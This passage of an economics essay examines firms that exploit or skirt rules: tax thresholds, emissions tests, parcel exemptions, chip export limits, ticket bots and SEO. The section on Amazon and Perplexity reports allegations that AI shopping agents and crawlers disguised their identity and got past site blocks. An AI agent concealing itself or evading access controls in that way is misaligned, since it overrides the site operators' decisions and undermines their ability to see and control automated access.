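- Some managers are honest or dislike risk, and others have better things to do than watch a revenue threshold.

These obstacles don't seem to have weakened between 1995 and 2007, and the bunching was about as large at the end as at the beginning. Selection would have needed far longer than that to change it. The €19,500 is nearly 9 percent of a typical firm's profit after tax at that size. If a firm that reinvests all its profits grows by 8 percent a year, one that also takes this saving grows by 8.7 percent. At those rates, firms that take the saving would need more than 200 years to go from a third of the market to two-thirds. The survival of firms that don't take it is therefore weak evidence against selection, though selection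 through reinvested profits does seem too slow to matter when the saving is this small.

Large American companies have also paid more than the lowest tax rates available. Tax bills vary widely from year to year, so Martin and colleagues added up several years of taxes, as Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew (2008) had done.

| Taxes paid as a share of profits | 1994–97 | 2014–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest firms in each industry | 29.8% | 23.8% |
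| Other listed firms | 30.1% | 25.5% |

The official rate was 35 percent throughout. Avoidance clearly increased, especially among the leaders, but after twenty years both groups were still paying around a quarter of their profits in tax. Some of these firms, like the grocers with no operations abroad, had no realistic way to avoid more tax. Others may have judged that a scheme would cost too much in fees and disputes, or feared what customers would think of it. Only firms that declined an opportunity count against the claim, and the averages can't separate them from firms that never had one.

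### The 15 percent minimum tax

Reporting rules make tax avoidance easier to detect, and the global minimum tax, often called Pillar Two, makes it less profitable for multinationals. About 135 countries agreed that groups with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in each country. If a group's profits in one country are taxed at 5 percent, a top-up tax of 10 percent makes up the difference. The revenue threshold excludes most companies, but groups above it account for about 95 percent of the profits shifted to tax havens, according to an estimate cited in *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming* (2026).

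In the model used by Bajgar and colleagues, a group moves profits to a haven until the tax it saves on the next euro equals the cost of moving and defending that euro. Moving a euro from a country that taxes at 25 percent to a haven that taxes at zero used to save 25 cents, but with a 15 percent minimum tax it saves 10. If the cost of moving another euro rises in proportion to the amount already moved, the group will shift 60 percent less, though it will continue to shift some because doing so still saves tax.

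By late 2026 Ireland expected the top-up tax to raise €5 billion the following year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Saudi Arabia will introduce its own top-up tax in January 2027, Ata (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*. The largest exception is a carve-out for the United States, and Baker (2026) asks whether the tax has survived it in *KPMG's Tim Sarson on the UK Budget, pillar two, and taxing billionaires*. An exemption that covered some multinationals but not their competitors would give the exempt ones the kind of cost advantage that raised sales in the American data.

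*Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, although some people there had worried that multinationals would leave. These forecasts don't show whether profit shifting has fallen, because a haven that starts taxing profits could gain revenue either way. If groups used to book €10 billion of profits in a haven that charged no tax, and they now move 60 percent of it elsewhere, the haven can still collect €600 million by taxing the remaining €4 billion at 15 percent.

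Speck also asks whether countries will now compete for multinationals in other ways, such as tax incentives. If a country collects 15 percent and returns part of it as a subsidy, a multinational could comply with the minimum tax and still have a reason to move its profits there.

The tax also gives groups more reason to stay below €750 million in revenue. Until now, a group just below the threshold mainly avoided some paperwork and scrutiny. A group with revenue of €740 million and profits of €74 million, all taxed at 5 percent, would owe another €7.4 million a year if it grew past the threshold and the minimum tax applied in full. If the excess that Hugger found below €750 million is real, it should grow as more countries adopt the tax.

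## Gray-market practices and products fitted to official tests

The tax studies followed thousands of firms, including many that passed up a saving. Histories of a single industry show in more detail how rivals and regulators responded to one another, but most cover conduct that somebody discovered and objected to. They rarely cover a manufacturer that stayed well within a limit, or one that went close to it and gained nothing. The well-known cases involving cars, parcels, chips and software agents are therefore a poor guide to how often conduct at the edge of the rules is profitable. They are more useful for seeing whether rivals copied the first firms, and what happened when the rule changed.

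### Cars that did well in the laboratory

In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on carbon dioxide emissions from new cars, which it began to enforce in 2012. The limit applied to the average emissions of all the cars a manufacturer sold, so it could still sell models above the limit if it sold enough below it. No manufacturer met the limit when the EU announced it. If manufacturers had changed nothing, they would have owed an average of €1,250 per car in fines.

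The emissions figures came from a laboratory test in which a professional driver drove the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds. The manufacturers paid the test facilities, and the rules didn't expressly forbid them from sending a modified car. A manufacturer could therefore meet the limit by building cars that used less fuel, or by preparing its test cars to do well in the laboratory.

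Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the official fuel ratings with fuel-card records from 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, most of them in company cars. In 1998, when their data begin, cars used about 12 percent more fuel on the road than their ratings implied. For 2014 models the gap was almost 55 percent. The average rating fell from 6.2 liters per 100 kilometers in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, but consumption on the road was still 5.9 liters. They estimate that about 65 percent of the improvement in the ratings since the policy began was false.

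The rise in the gap is probably not due to people driving company cars harder than their own, because that would have widened the gap in earlier years too, when it was small and fairly stable. The estimated rise is between 34 and 46 percentage points in the main versions of the analysis, depending on how they adjust for factors such as the car's age.

Every manufacturer's gap grew, and the largest gaps were at Renault, Toyota and Ford. Differences between models did not widen, though they would have if a few firms had gamed the test much harder than the rest. No firm obviously gained market share, because every firm was gaming the test. The whole industry moved to the edge of the rules within about seven years, and this did not require gaming firms to drive out honest ones.

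An honest manufacturer would have had a strong reason to game its ratings as the others did. Reynaert and Sallee simulated the European car market under a policy that required ratings to fall by 5 percent. In their simulation, gaming lowered a car's rating by 5 percent without changing its fuel use.

| Change in the firm's profit | No policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The only firm that games | +20% | +38% |
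| The only firm that stays honest | −10% | −16% |

The policy nearly doubles the reward for being the only firm that games. The study's introduction describes this as roughly a tripling, which doesn't match the detailed results. The extra profit a firm would keep also depends on the legal and regulatory costs of gaming, which the simulation doesn't estimate.

Car buyers may have benefited. To comply honestly by changing which cars it sells, a manufacturer has to raise the prices of its less efficient models, and gaming lets it avoid this. In the simulation, this left buyers €215 per household better off, even though false ratings led some of them to choose the wrong car, a loss of about €17. But if manufacturers could have complied by adding fuel-saving technology that costs less than buyers would pay for it, gaming leaves buyers €375 worse off. Gaming harms the climate in both scenarios.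 In the first, the average new car uses slightly more fuel than it would have with no policy, and people buy more cars.

### Volkswagen and the other diesel makers

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized the laboratory test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while the test lasted. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US law allowed. The law expressly prohibits such "defeat devices", and Volkswagen misled the officials who asked about the high readings, so this was evasion rather than skillful use of a lenient test. For years the company had little risk of punishment because the official test couldn't detect the software. Researchers found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It also bore the cost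 of buying back cars, and its share price and reputation suffered.

Some other manufacturers also broke the rules, though they had presented their conduct as lawful avoidance. Many diesel cars cleaned their exhaust less thoroughly in cold or hot weather, which manufacturers defended under an exception for protecting the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius was also a defeat device, and that the exception covered it only in narrow circumstances.

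Collusion, as well as competition, contributed to what went wrong with diesel cars. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The three companies had the technology to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but they stayed near the legal minimum because they had agreed not to compete on cleaner exhaust. More competition might have led them to exceed the minimum by more, at least if buyers cared about clean exhaust.

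The EU began to introduce a stricter laboratory test in 2017 and added road tests for nitrogen oxides. It also began requiring new cars to record their fuel use. Among cars registered in 2021, petrol models used about 24 percent more fuel than their ratings and diesel models about 18 percent more. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the Dutch ones, but the gap seems to have shrunk by more than half. It was far larger for plug-in hybrids, whose carbon dioxide emissions on the road averaged about three and a half times their official figure. The official figure assumed drivers would charge the battery and use it much more than they did. Manufacturers could therefore still lower their official fleet averages by selling plug-in hybrids, while actual emissions fell much less.

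### Parcels worth less than $800

From 2016 a person in the United States could import goods worth up to $800 a day without paying duty. The EU exempted parcels worth up to €150. Such exemptions save customs officers from collecting small sums, but they also affect how sellers ship goods.

Suppose a shop imports 10,000 dresses in one container, each declared at $10. At a duty of 25 percent, the shop pays $25,000. A seller in China that mails the same dresses one at a time to American customers pays no duty, although it spends more on postage. The number of duty-free parcels entering the United States rose from about 140 million in fiscal year 2015 to 1.36 billion in fiscal year 2024. The EU received about 4.6 billion low-value parcels in 2024, roughly twice as many as in 2023, and around nine in ten came from China.

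The American parcels of 2024 were worth about $65 billion in total, or less than $50 each on average. Most were nowhere near the $800 limit, so a search for bunching just below it would have missed most of this trade. In this lawful gray-market practice, sellers gained by dividing one large shipment into thousands of small ones, like the owner who split one factory into two companies.

Understating a parcel's value to get it under the limit is evasion. The European Commission has estimated that up to 65 percent of low-value parcels entering the EU were declared below their true value.

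Two online retailers with Chinese roots, Shein and Temu, gained the most. A committee of the US House of Representatives estimated in 2023 that they probably sent more than 30 percent of the duty-free parcels arriving each day. It contrasted them with Gap, which had paid $700 million in import duties in 2022. Amazon, which had built its business on warehouses close to its customers, copied them in November 2024 by opening a store called Haul that sent cheap goods directly from China. The exemption was only part of the reason Shein and Temu grew. Shein was also unusually quick at turning new designs into small batches of clothing, and Temu spent heavily on advertising.

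The United States ended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong on May 2, 2025, and for the rest of the world on August 29. In May, the value of small parcels sent from China to the United States was about 40 percent lower than a year earlier. Temu temporarily stopped shipping directly from China to American customers and sold goods already in American warehouses. In August, many foreign postal services stopped accepting parcels for the United States because they had no system for collecting the duties, and postal traffic to the country briefly fell by about 80 percent. Congress has also passed a law repealing the exemption from July 2027.

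In December 2025 the EU's member states agreed that from July 2026 they would charge €3 for each type of item in a low-value parcel. The charge is 60 percent of the price of a €5 item and 3 percent of the price of a €100 item. Five identical shirts in one parcel incur the same €3 charge as one shirt, which gives sellers a reason to combine orders instead of splitting them.

Sellers that had relied on the exemption lost their cost advantage over retailers that imported by container within months, although nobody had accused most of them of breaking a rule. But by 2025 American shoppers knew Temu and Shein well, and the two companies could keep selling to them from local warehouses. A firm that uses a temporary gap in the rules to win lasting customers can end up better off even after the gap closes.

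### Chips designed for an export limit

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which chips exchange data with each other. A chip below either limit could still be exported. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by slowing the connections of its best chips while keeping their computing performance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes these designs as legal.

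Nvidia hid nothing, and a government that publishes which chips need a license arguably invites manufacturers to build ones that don't. But the published limit was a poor proxy for what the government wanted to prevent. According to CSET, officials believed that the new chips could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, dropped the limit on connection speed. It instead restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, roughly a chip's performance relative to its area. Officials said this would cover the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported. The following month, Nvidia warned investors that sales to China and other affected countries would fall sharply (King, 2023, *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China*).

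The revised rule also created a "gray zone" for some chips below the new limits. According to Mondaq, exporters had to notify the government before shipping chips that stayed within the limits but went against the rule's original purpose. This requirement resembles a purpose-based rule against tax avoidance. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit and it still enabled China to do AI work, she would restrict it the next day.

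Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, despite the threat. It had much less computing power than Nvidia's best chips but a lot of fast memory, which made it useful for running trained models. The US government did not require a license for it until April 2025.

| Date | Change in US policy | Result for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on performance and connection speed | Designs the A800 and H800 |
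| October 2023 | New limits cover the A800 and H800 | Designs the H20 |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a license | Writes down $4.5 billion |
| July 2025 | Government signals that it might allow H20 sales | May be able to resume them |
| February 2026 | License for a small number of H200 chips | Still no H200 revenue from China at a later earnings call |

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 products, about a tenth of its revenue, in the quarter when the license requirement began. The Decoder reports that Nvidia had to give up another $2.5 billion in planned shipments and that the $4.5 billion write-down covered stock and purchase commitments. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, had also designed a chip for China and expected to lose up to $800 million from the same policy change.

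These losses weren't punishments, since neither company had broken the rule, but they affect incentives in a similar way. A product made for one limit loses much of its value when the limit moves. A much weaker chip would have been safer from a change in policy, but fewer Chinese customers would have wanted it. Even after the write-down, designing for the limit may well have been profitable for Nvidia, because it earned several years of revenue in China that it would otherwise have lost.

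The government then loosened the restrictions again. In July 2025 it signaled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). In December President Trump decided to allow exports of the more powerful H200, but Nvidia hadn't sold any to China by late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia then received a license to export a small number, subject to US inspection and a 25 percent duty. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the Chinese government would let them in.

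On a later earnings call, Nvidia still reported no revenue from H200 sales to China and assumed no data-center sales there in its forecast, according to The Daily Upside. China had once provided as much as 20 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that export controls help Chinese chipmakers grow. If he is right, Chinese competitors, which were never subject to the export limit, took the market share that Nvidia had protected by designing chips to meet it.

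### Amazon and the shopping agents

Commercial agents that shop or collect information online face several kinds of rules, and breaking some of them isn't illegal in itself.

| Rule | What it is | What a violator risks |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | A contract between a platform and its users | The platform may block access or sue for breach of contract |
| robots.txt | A file in which a website asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages | The website may block them |
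| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | A US law against unauthorized access to computers | Lawsuits and criminal charges |
| BOTS Act | A US law against bypassing limits on ticket purchases | Lawsuits by federal or state authorities |

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can find and buy products through a customer's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be allowed to use the store. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to give the assistant a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

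In an October 31, 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising its Comet browser as Google Chrome. A few days later, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. According to PPC Land, the complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past it. These are Amazon's allegations, not court findings.

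Perplexity argued that its customers were the ones visiting Amazon and that the assistant was only a tool they used. It also suggested that Amazon sued more out of concern for advertising than for security, since an assistant that goes straight to a product shows its user fewer advertisements. FindLaw reports that Amazon denied this and said it was concerned about a "degraded shopping experience".

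On March 9, 2026, a federal district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court reasoned that a customer's permission wasn't enough without Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that order. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges agreed with Perplexity that, on the facts before them, the customer was accessing Amazon's computers with a tool. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

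The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of such agents criminally liable. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep the assistant out on September 10.

The August ruling is narrow. It concerns a temporary order, so the lawsuit continues, and the judges limited it to the meaning of "access" in computer-access law. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms with its own users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves those users, since Amazon might now have a claim against them instead.

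Amazon then relied more on contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

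The block on Muse is a small example of correlated removal because every customer who tried to use it on Amazon could lose access at about the same time. For an agent that Amazon hasn't approved, the enforcement threshold is the point at which Amazon can recognize it. Amazon can easily block an agent that identifies itself, so a company whose customers want to shop there has a reason not to identify its agent. If more platforms refuse access to agents that identify themselves, competition may push even developers who would be willing to disclose toward less transparent agents.

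Neither side's conduct is plainly better for shoppers. An agent that compares prices and ignores advertising could save its user money, which helps explain the appeals court's view that an injunction would "impair consumer choice". Amazon has a reasonable interest in knowing who is using its customers' accounts, but it also earns money when people browse its store themselves. There are no good figures yet on whether Perplexity gained customers from agents that Amazon couldn't easily identify.

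### Crawlers that ignore robots.txt

Website owners have used robots.txt files since the 1990s to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI companies, not to visit certain pages. The technical standard for these files states that they don't control access. A crawler can ignore the file, and doing so doesn't by itself break a law, although copying the pages might infringe copyright or breach the website's terms.

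TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, estimated that AI crawlers ignored robots.txt in 3.3 percent of their page requests at the end of 2024 and in about 13 percent by the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and its publishers may not be typical of the web. The figure also rises when more websites prohibit crawling, even if crawlers behave as they did before.

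A 2025 Duke University study also found that compliance was selective. Crawlers were less likely to follow stricter instructions, and some AI search crawlers rarely checked the robots.txt file. One would expect this pattern if crawler operators complied when they had little to lose, because they lose less by slowing a crawler down than by giving up the content.

In August 2025 Cloudflare, which sells protection against unwanted crawlers, set up new websites that prohibited all crawling, then asked AI services about the sites' contents. It accused Perplexity of using disguised crawlers to read the pages anyway, and reported that OpenAI's crawler had stopped when it met the prohibition. Perplexity disputed this, saying that Cloudflare had confused its crawlers with visits made on behalf of users, much the same distinction that it later drew in the Amazon case. If Cloudflare was right, the two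 competitors treated the same prohibition differently, as the claim requires. But OpenAI was far larger than Perplexity before and after the test, so there is no sign that the more cautious company was falling behind.

### Ticket bots

Ticket sellers often limit how many tickets one person can buy, and brokers use software to get around the limits and resell at higher prices. For years, brokers who did this mainly violated the seller's terms. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster sued RMG, which supplied such software to brokers, and won on several legal grounds. Goldman raises the case when discussing Perplexity because the court held RMG responsible for what its customers did with the software.

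The BOTS Act of 2016 turned part of this contractual rule into federal law. It bans bypassing the technical controls that enforce a seller's ticket limits and knowingly selling tickets obtained that way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law nationally, took more than four years to bring its first cases. In January 2021 it announced settlements with three New York brokers that it accused of buying more than 150,000 tickets. The judgments came to more than $31 million, but the FTC accepted about $3.7 million because the brokers couldn't afford the full amount. That is roughly $25 per ticket, which a broker could easily earn back on a popular concert.

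The FTC became more active in 2025. In August it sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that it had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets in a little over a year. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets per buyer, the broker allegedly bought 273 tickets through 49 accounts. That is an average of fewer than six tickets per account, so someone checking the accounts one by one could have found every purchase within the limit, even though the broker's total was more than 45 times the limit.

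In September 2025 the FTC and seven states also sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. They alleged that Ticketmaster knowingly let brokers exceed its ticket limits because it earned a fee on the original sale and more fees when brokers resold the tickets on its site. Live Nation disputes this. If the allegation is true, Ticketmaster, like the New York garages that inspected their own customers' cars, would have lost business by enforcing the rules strictly. Brokers would have had less reason to stay within the posted limit, and fans who obeyed it would have had fewer tickets left to buy.

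## Search-engine gaming as a repeated contest over a moving line

Ticketmaster's limits were numerical, so adding up a broker's purchases showed whether the broker had exceeded them. Search engine rules are harder to apply because many depend on why a website published a page. They also keep changing. Website owners adjust their pages to rank higher, the search engine revises its rules or ranking formula, and the owners adjust again.

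### What one place in the ranking is worth

People mostly click on results near the top. Suppose 10,000 people a month search for "best headphones", and 30 percent of them click the first result, 15 percent the second and 2 percent the tenth. A review site that earns 10 cents per visitor makes $300 a month in first place, $150 in second and $20 in tenth. If the search engine scores the top two pages at 81 and 80, the second site can double its income and halve its rival's by gaining two points. Unlike the factory, which saved the same amount on every extra tonne it discharged, a site that improves its score slightly can gain nothing or double its income, and most of what it gains comes from other sites.

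Search engine optimization, or SEO, means changing a site to raise its position in search results. Much of it breaks no rule. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) puts the industry's value at $80 billion and cites a study in which 58 percent of more than 250,000 results were certainly optimized.

Suppose the second site could reach first place by breaking a rule. It would earn $300 a month until it was penalized, then nothing for the year that the penalty removed it from the results. On average, it would earn more this way than by staying in second place unless the chance of a penalty was above about 8 percent a month.

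### How Google enforces its rules

Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently. Its published policies cover practices such as buying links to raise a page's rank or generating masses of pages of little use to readers. Automated systems look for violations, and human reviewers sometimes impose a penalty called a manual action. Both the systems and the reviewers can lower pages in the results or remove them. After a manual action, Google notifies the site's owner, who can ask it to reconsider.

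Google releases spam updates that affect many sites at once. Rijo reports in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026) that the August 2026 update was the third that year and introduced no new policy categories. A site can therefore lose its search ranking even though neither the site nor the written rules have changed.

Many of Google's policies are standards rather than rules in Kaplow's sense, because they forbid pages made "primarily" to manipulate rankings. Two sites could publish nearly the same page for different reasons, and a reviewer would have to guess each site's purpose. Enforcement can also be stricter or looser than the written policies, because Google reserves the right to act against spam they don't list and says that in some cases it won't act against content published to exploit another site's standing.

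Site owners have reason to look for the threshold by checking how their pages rank after each change. Google's policies forbid automated searches for this purpose. Since September 2026, according to trade press reports collected in *User First Intelligence* (2026), Google has also sent altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings. Ahrefs, which sells rank tracking, said 5 to 20 percent of result pages were affected, depending on the provider. If the reports are right, Google is making its results harder for outsiders to measure and keeping site owners uncertain about the threshold, which should make them more cautious.

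### Renting out a newspaper's standing

Google generally assumes that a new page is about as good as the other pages on the same site. A coupon page on a respected newspaper's site therefore has an advantage over the same page on an unknown site, and a coupon company may pay the newspaper to host it. The search industry calls this practice "parasite SEO". Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a trusted site to publish its content.

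Google announced a policy against the practice in March 2024 and gave sites two months to prepare. The line then moved several times.

| Date | What the policy covered |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Third-party pages meant to manipulate rankings, with little or no oversight by the host |
| September 2024 | The same, with close oversight defined as the host producing unique content itself, including through freelancers |
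| November 2024 | Third-party pages meant to exploit the host's standing, however closely the host is involved |
| August 2026 | Third-party pages on a site mainly because of its standing, with reviewers checking for enough input or oversight from the host |

The first version of Google's site reputation abuse policy, explained in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), allowed coupon pages if the publisher was actively involved in producing them. Eight months later, Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) stated that no amount of involvement changed the nature of third-party content. Google had seen licensing agreements, partial ownership and other complicated arrangements between publishers and their partners. These may have been real collaborations or attempts to satisfy the policy's wording, and a reviewer would have struggled to tell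 which. The current guidance considers the host's involvement again.

Google reclassified freelance content without any change in what freelancers did. In September 2024 it counted their work as the host site's own, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Web Search Spam Policies*. By December it counted the work as third-party content, though not as a violation by itself. One of Google's current examples is a news site with a cooking section by a freelancer, which is unlikely to face action.

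### Penalties and complaints

Enforcement began in the United States in May 2024 and reached Europe in January 2025. In Germany, news sites had filled the top results for discount codes from the retailer Zalando, but those pages were gone after the first manual actions (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites*, 2025). In Italy, a search specialist reported that every section run by an outside company had disappeared except one at the news agency Ansa (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe*, 2025).

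Publishers objected that Google was punishing ordinary business. In the European Publishers Council's *European Press Publishers Call for EC Measures Against Google’s "Site Reputation Abuse"*, four associations complained of severe traffic losses, secret criteria and inconsistent penalties, and said many media companies kept quiet for fear of retaliation. The German media company Meraki filed its own complaint with the European Commission, Foo reported for Reuters.

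British publishers accepted that the problem was real. Richard Reeves, who heads their Association of Online Publishers, collected members' experiences in *Google’s site reputation abuse policy* (2025). One member stopped working with outside coupon companies as soon as Google announced the policy and moved all the work in-house. Google penalized it anyway, and its coupon traffic never recovered. If this account is complete, the publisher gained nothing from its caution, which is how the third premise of the claim can fail.

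Another member found the policy useful because the commercial sections that had escaped a penalty showed everyone else the minimum they had to meet. Firms rarely admit that they look to the enforcement threshold for guidance. The written policy was too vague to follow, so publishers studied who was still ranking. Reeves complains that publishers had to make major business decisions by "educated guesswork".

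### The European investigation

On November 13, 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's anti-spam policy treated publishers fairly and without discrimination, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). The investigation falls under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms treat the businesses that depend on them. The Commission hoped to finish within twelve months, and a violation could cost Google up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. The Current's *EU probes Google over alleged search bias against publishers* (2025) reported that the Commission had seen signs that Google was pushing pages so far down the results that they became effectively invisible.

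Google called the investigation misguided. It argued that without the policy, sites that pay for a better position would displace sites that compete on the merits of their own content, and it cited a German court that had found the policy valid and consistently applied. News Media Europe, a publishers' association, parodied this argument with a version in which publishers that rely on commercial partners lose their positions to competitors with "deep pockets". Both sides say they are defending honest sites from unfair competition, but they disagree about which sites are honest.

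The dispute is harder to settle because Google also competes for clicks. In a separate case, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google's rankings favor its own services, such as price comparison and flight search. This finding gives publishers a reason to doubt that Google sets its spam policy only to benefit people who search, though it doesn't make the policy wrong.

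Google had offered the Commission changes by May 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026). On August 28 it announced that from August 30 manual actions under this policy would no longer affect results for people searching from the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. They still apply everywhere else. The Commission's spokesman welcomed what he called the "repeal" of the policy and said the Commission would monitor its replacement, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). He did not announce the end of the investigation.

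Google's conduct resembles that of the firms in this dispute. It gave way where a regulator was threatening to fine it and kept the old penalty elsewhere. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) still warns that an overly broad use of the EU law could prevent Google from dealing with real threats to its search results.

### Demotion or separation

In the EEA, Google may now treat a rented section as separate from the rest of the site, so that it eventually ranks on its own merits. Rijo compares this to withdrawing a subsidy. Suppose a coupon section earns €50,000 a month when it benefits from a newspaper's standing in search, and would earn €10,000 as an independent site. Outside the EEA, a manual action can reduce its income to almost nothing, whereas inside the EEA the income falls gradually toward the €10,000 that the coupon company could have earned without the newspaper.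 The company therefore risks little by renting the section, apart from what it pays the newspaper.

This is close to the graduated charge in the factory example, which removed the gain from a violation but also the reason to keep a safety margin. Like that charge, it does less harm when applied by mistake. If a reviewer wrongly concludes that a coupon section is rented, the publisher loses the benefit of its name under separation, while a demotion can remove the section from search almost overnight, as Stanciuc notes in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026). Which remedy is better depends on how often reviewers are wrong, and Google hasn't published its error rate. Eligible sites can now take a dispute to mediation if Google rejects their reconsideration request.

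### A year of product reviews

Optimization can succeed even where enforcement is active. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues ran searches such as "best headphones" for 7,392 kinds of product. From October 2022 to September 2023, they saved the top 20 results about every two weeks from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They focused on affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader clicks or buys.

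Only a small share of the product reviews on the web contained affiliate links, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Higher-ranked pages had more of these links on average, and their text was longer, simpler and more repetitive. A basic research search engine, run on a collection of 200 million popular pages, returned far fewer affiliate pages and much less spam. But nobody has a reason to optimize pages for that engine, and site owners would soon start if millions of shoppers used it, so these results don't make it a better search engine.

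The correlation between affiliate content and rank could also arise because sites that already rank high earn more from each affiliate link, and so have more reason to add them. Bevendorff and colleagues caution that their measurements describe averages and can't predict the position of a single page.

Bevendorff and colleagues' study covered eleven substantial updates to Google's ranking. They found that search engines' updates, especially Google's, improved results only temporarily, and they conclude that the search engines seem to be losing the contest. Search Engine Roundtable notes that Google's results still improved slightly in some respects over the year. In He's simulation of 80 firms, regular rule changes had a weakness similar to the short-lived effect of search-engine updates.

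Even specialists had trouble saying what was spam. Two of the researchers independently sorted the most common sites into categories such as magazines, content farms and review spam, and they agreed on 76 percent. Most of their disagreements were about how to distinguish content farms from ordinary magazines or from outright spam. An automated system has to draw the same distinctions for the whole web.

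A later measurement suggests that the individual pages in Google's results change while their average quality stays much the same. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) ran a large set of searches in October 2023 and again in March 2024. On average, only 36 percent of the pages returned for a search the first time appeared again the second time. Google completed three general ranking updates and two spam updates during the study, but the average quality of the websites in the results changed little. The averages could hide larger changes in particular kinds of search. The study also concerned unreliable information, so results for product reviews may have changed differently.

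### Contests between authors

Researchers can't see why a commercial site rose or fell, so Oren Kurland, Moshe Tennenholtz and colleagues have organized their own contests. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) describes contests in which students wrote texts of up to 150 words for a given search query and earned extra course credit for ranking high. After seeing the ranking, they could revise their texts for the next round. A program also competed by revising texts to raise their rank. Five people judged each text's relevance and quality, and a text passed if at least three approved.

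According to *CSP* (2025), students already used the main strategy in their earliest contests, which was to imitate the documents that had ranked highest in previous rounds. This is sensible when the ranking formula is secret, because the winning document is the best available clue to what the formula rewards. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports the same behavior in contests between people and AI agents and among agents alone.

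As authors copy top-ranked documents, their own documents become more alike. This doesn't have to lower quality, since copying a good document can improve a bad one. The effect on quality depends on how well the ranking formula measures what readers want. If it gives too much weight to length, imitation spreads longer documents whether or not readers prefer them. Authors may also copy features that had nothing to do with the high ranking, as Alchian warned about firms that imitate lucky competitors.

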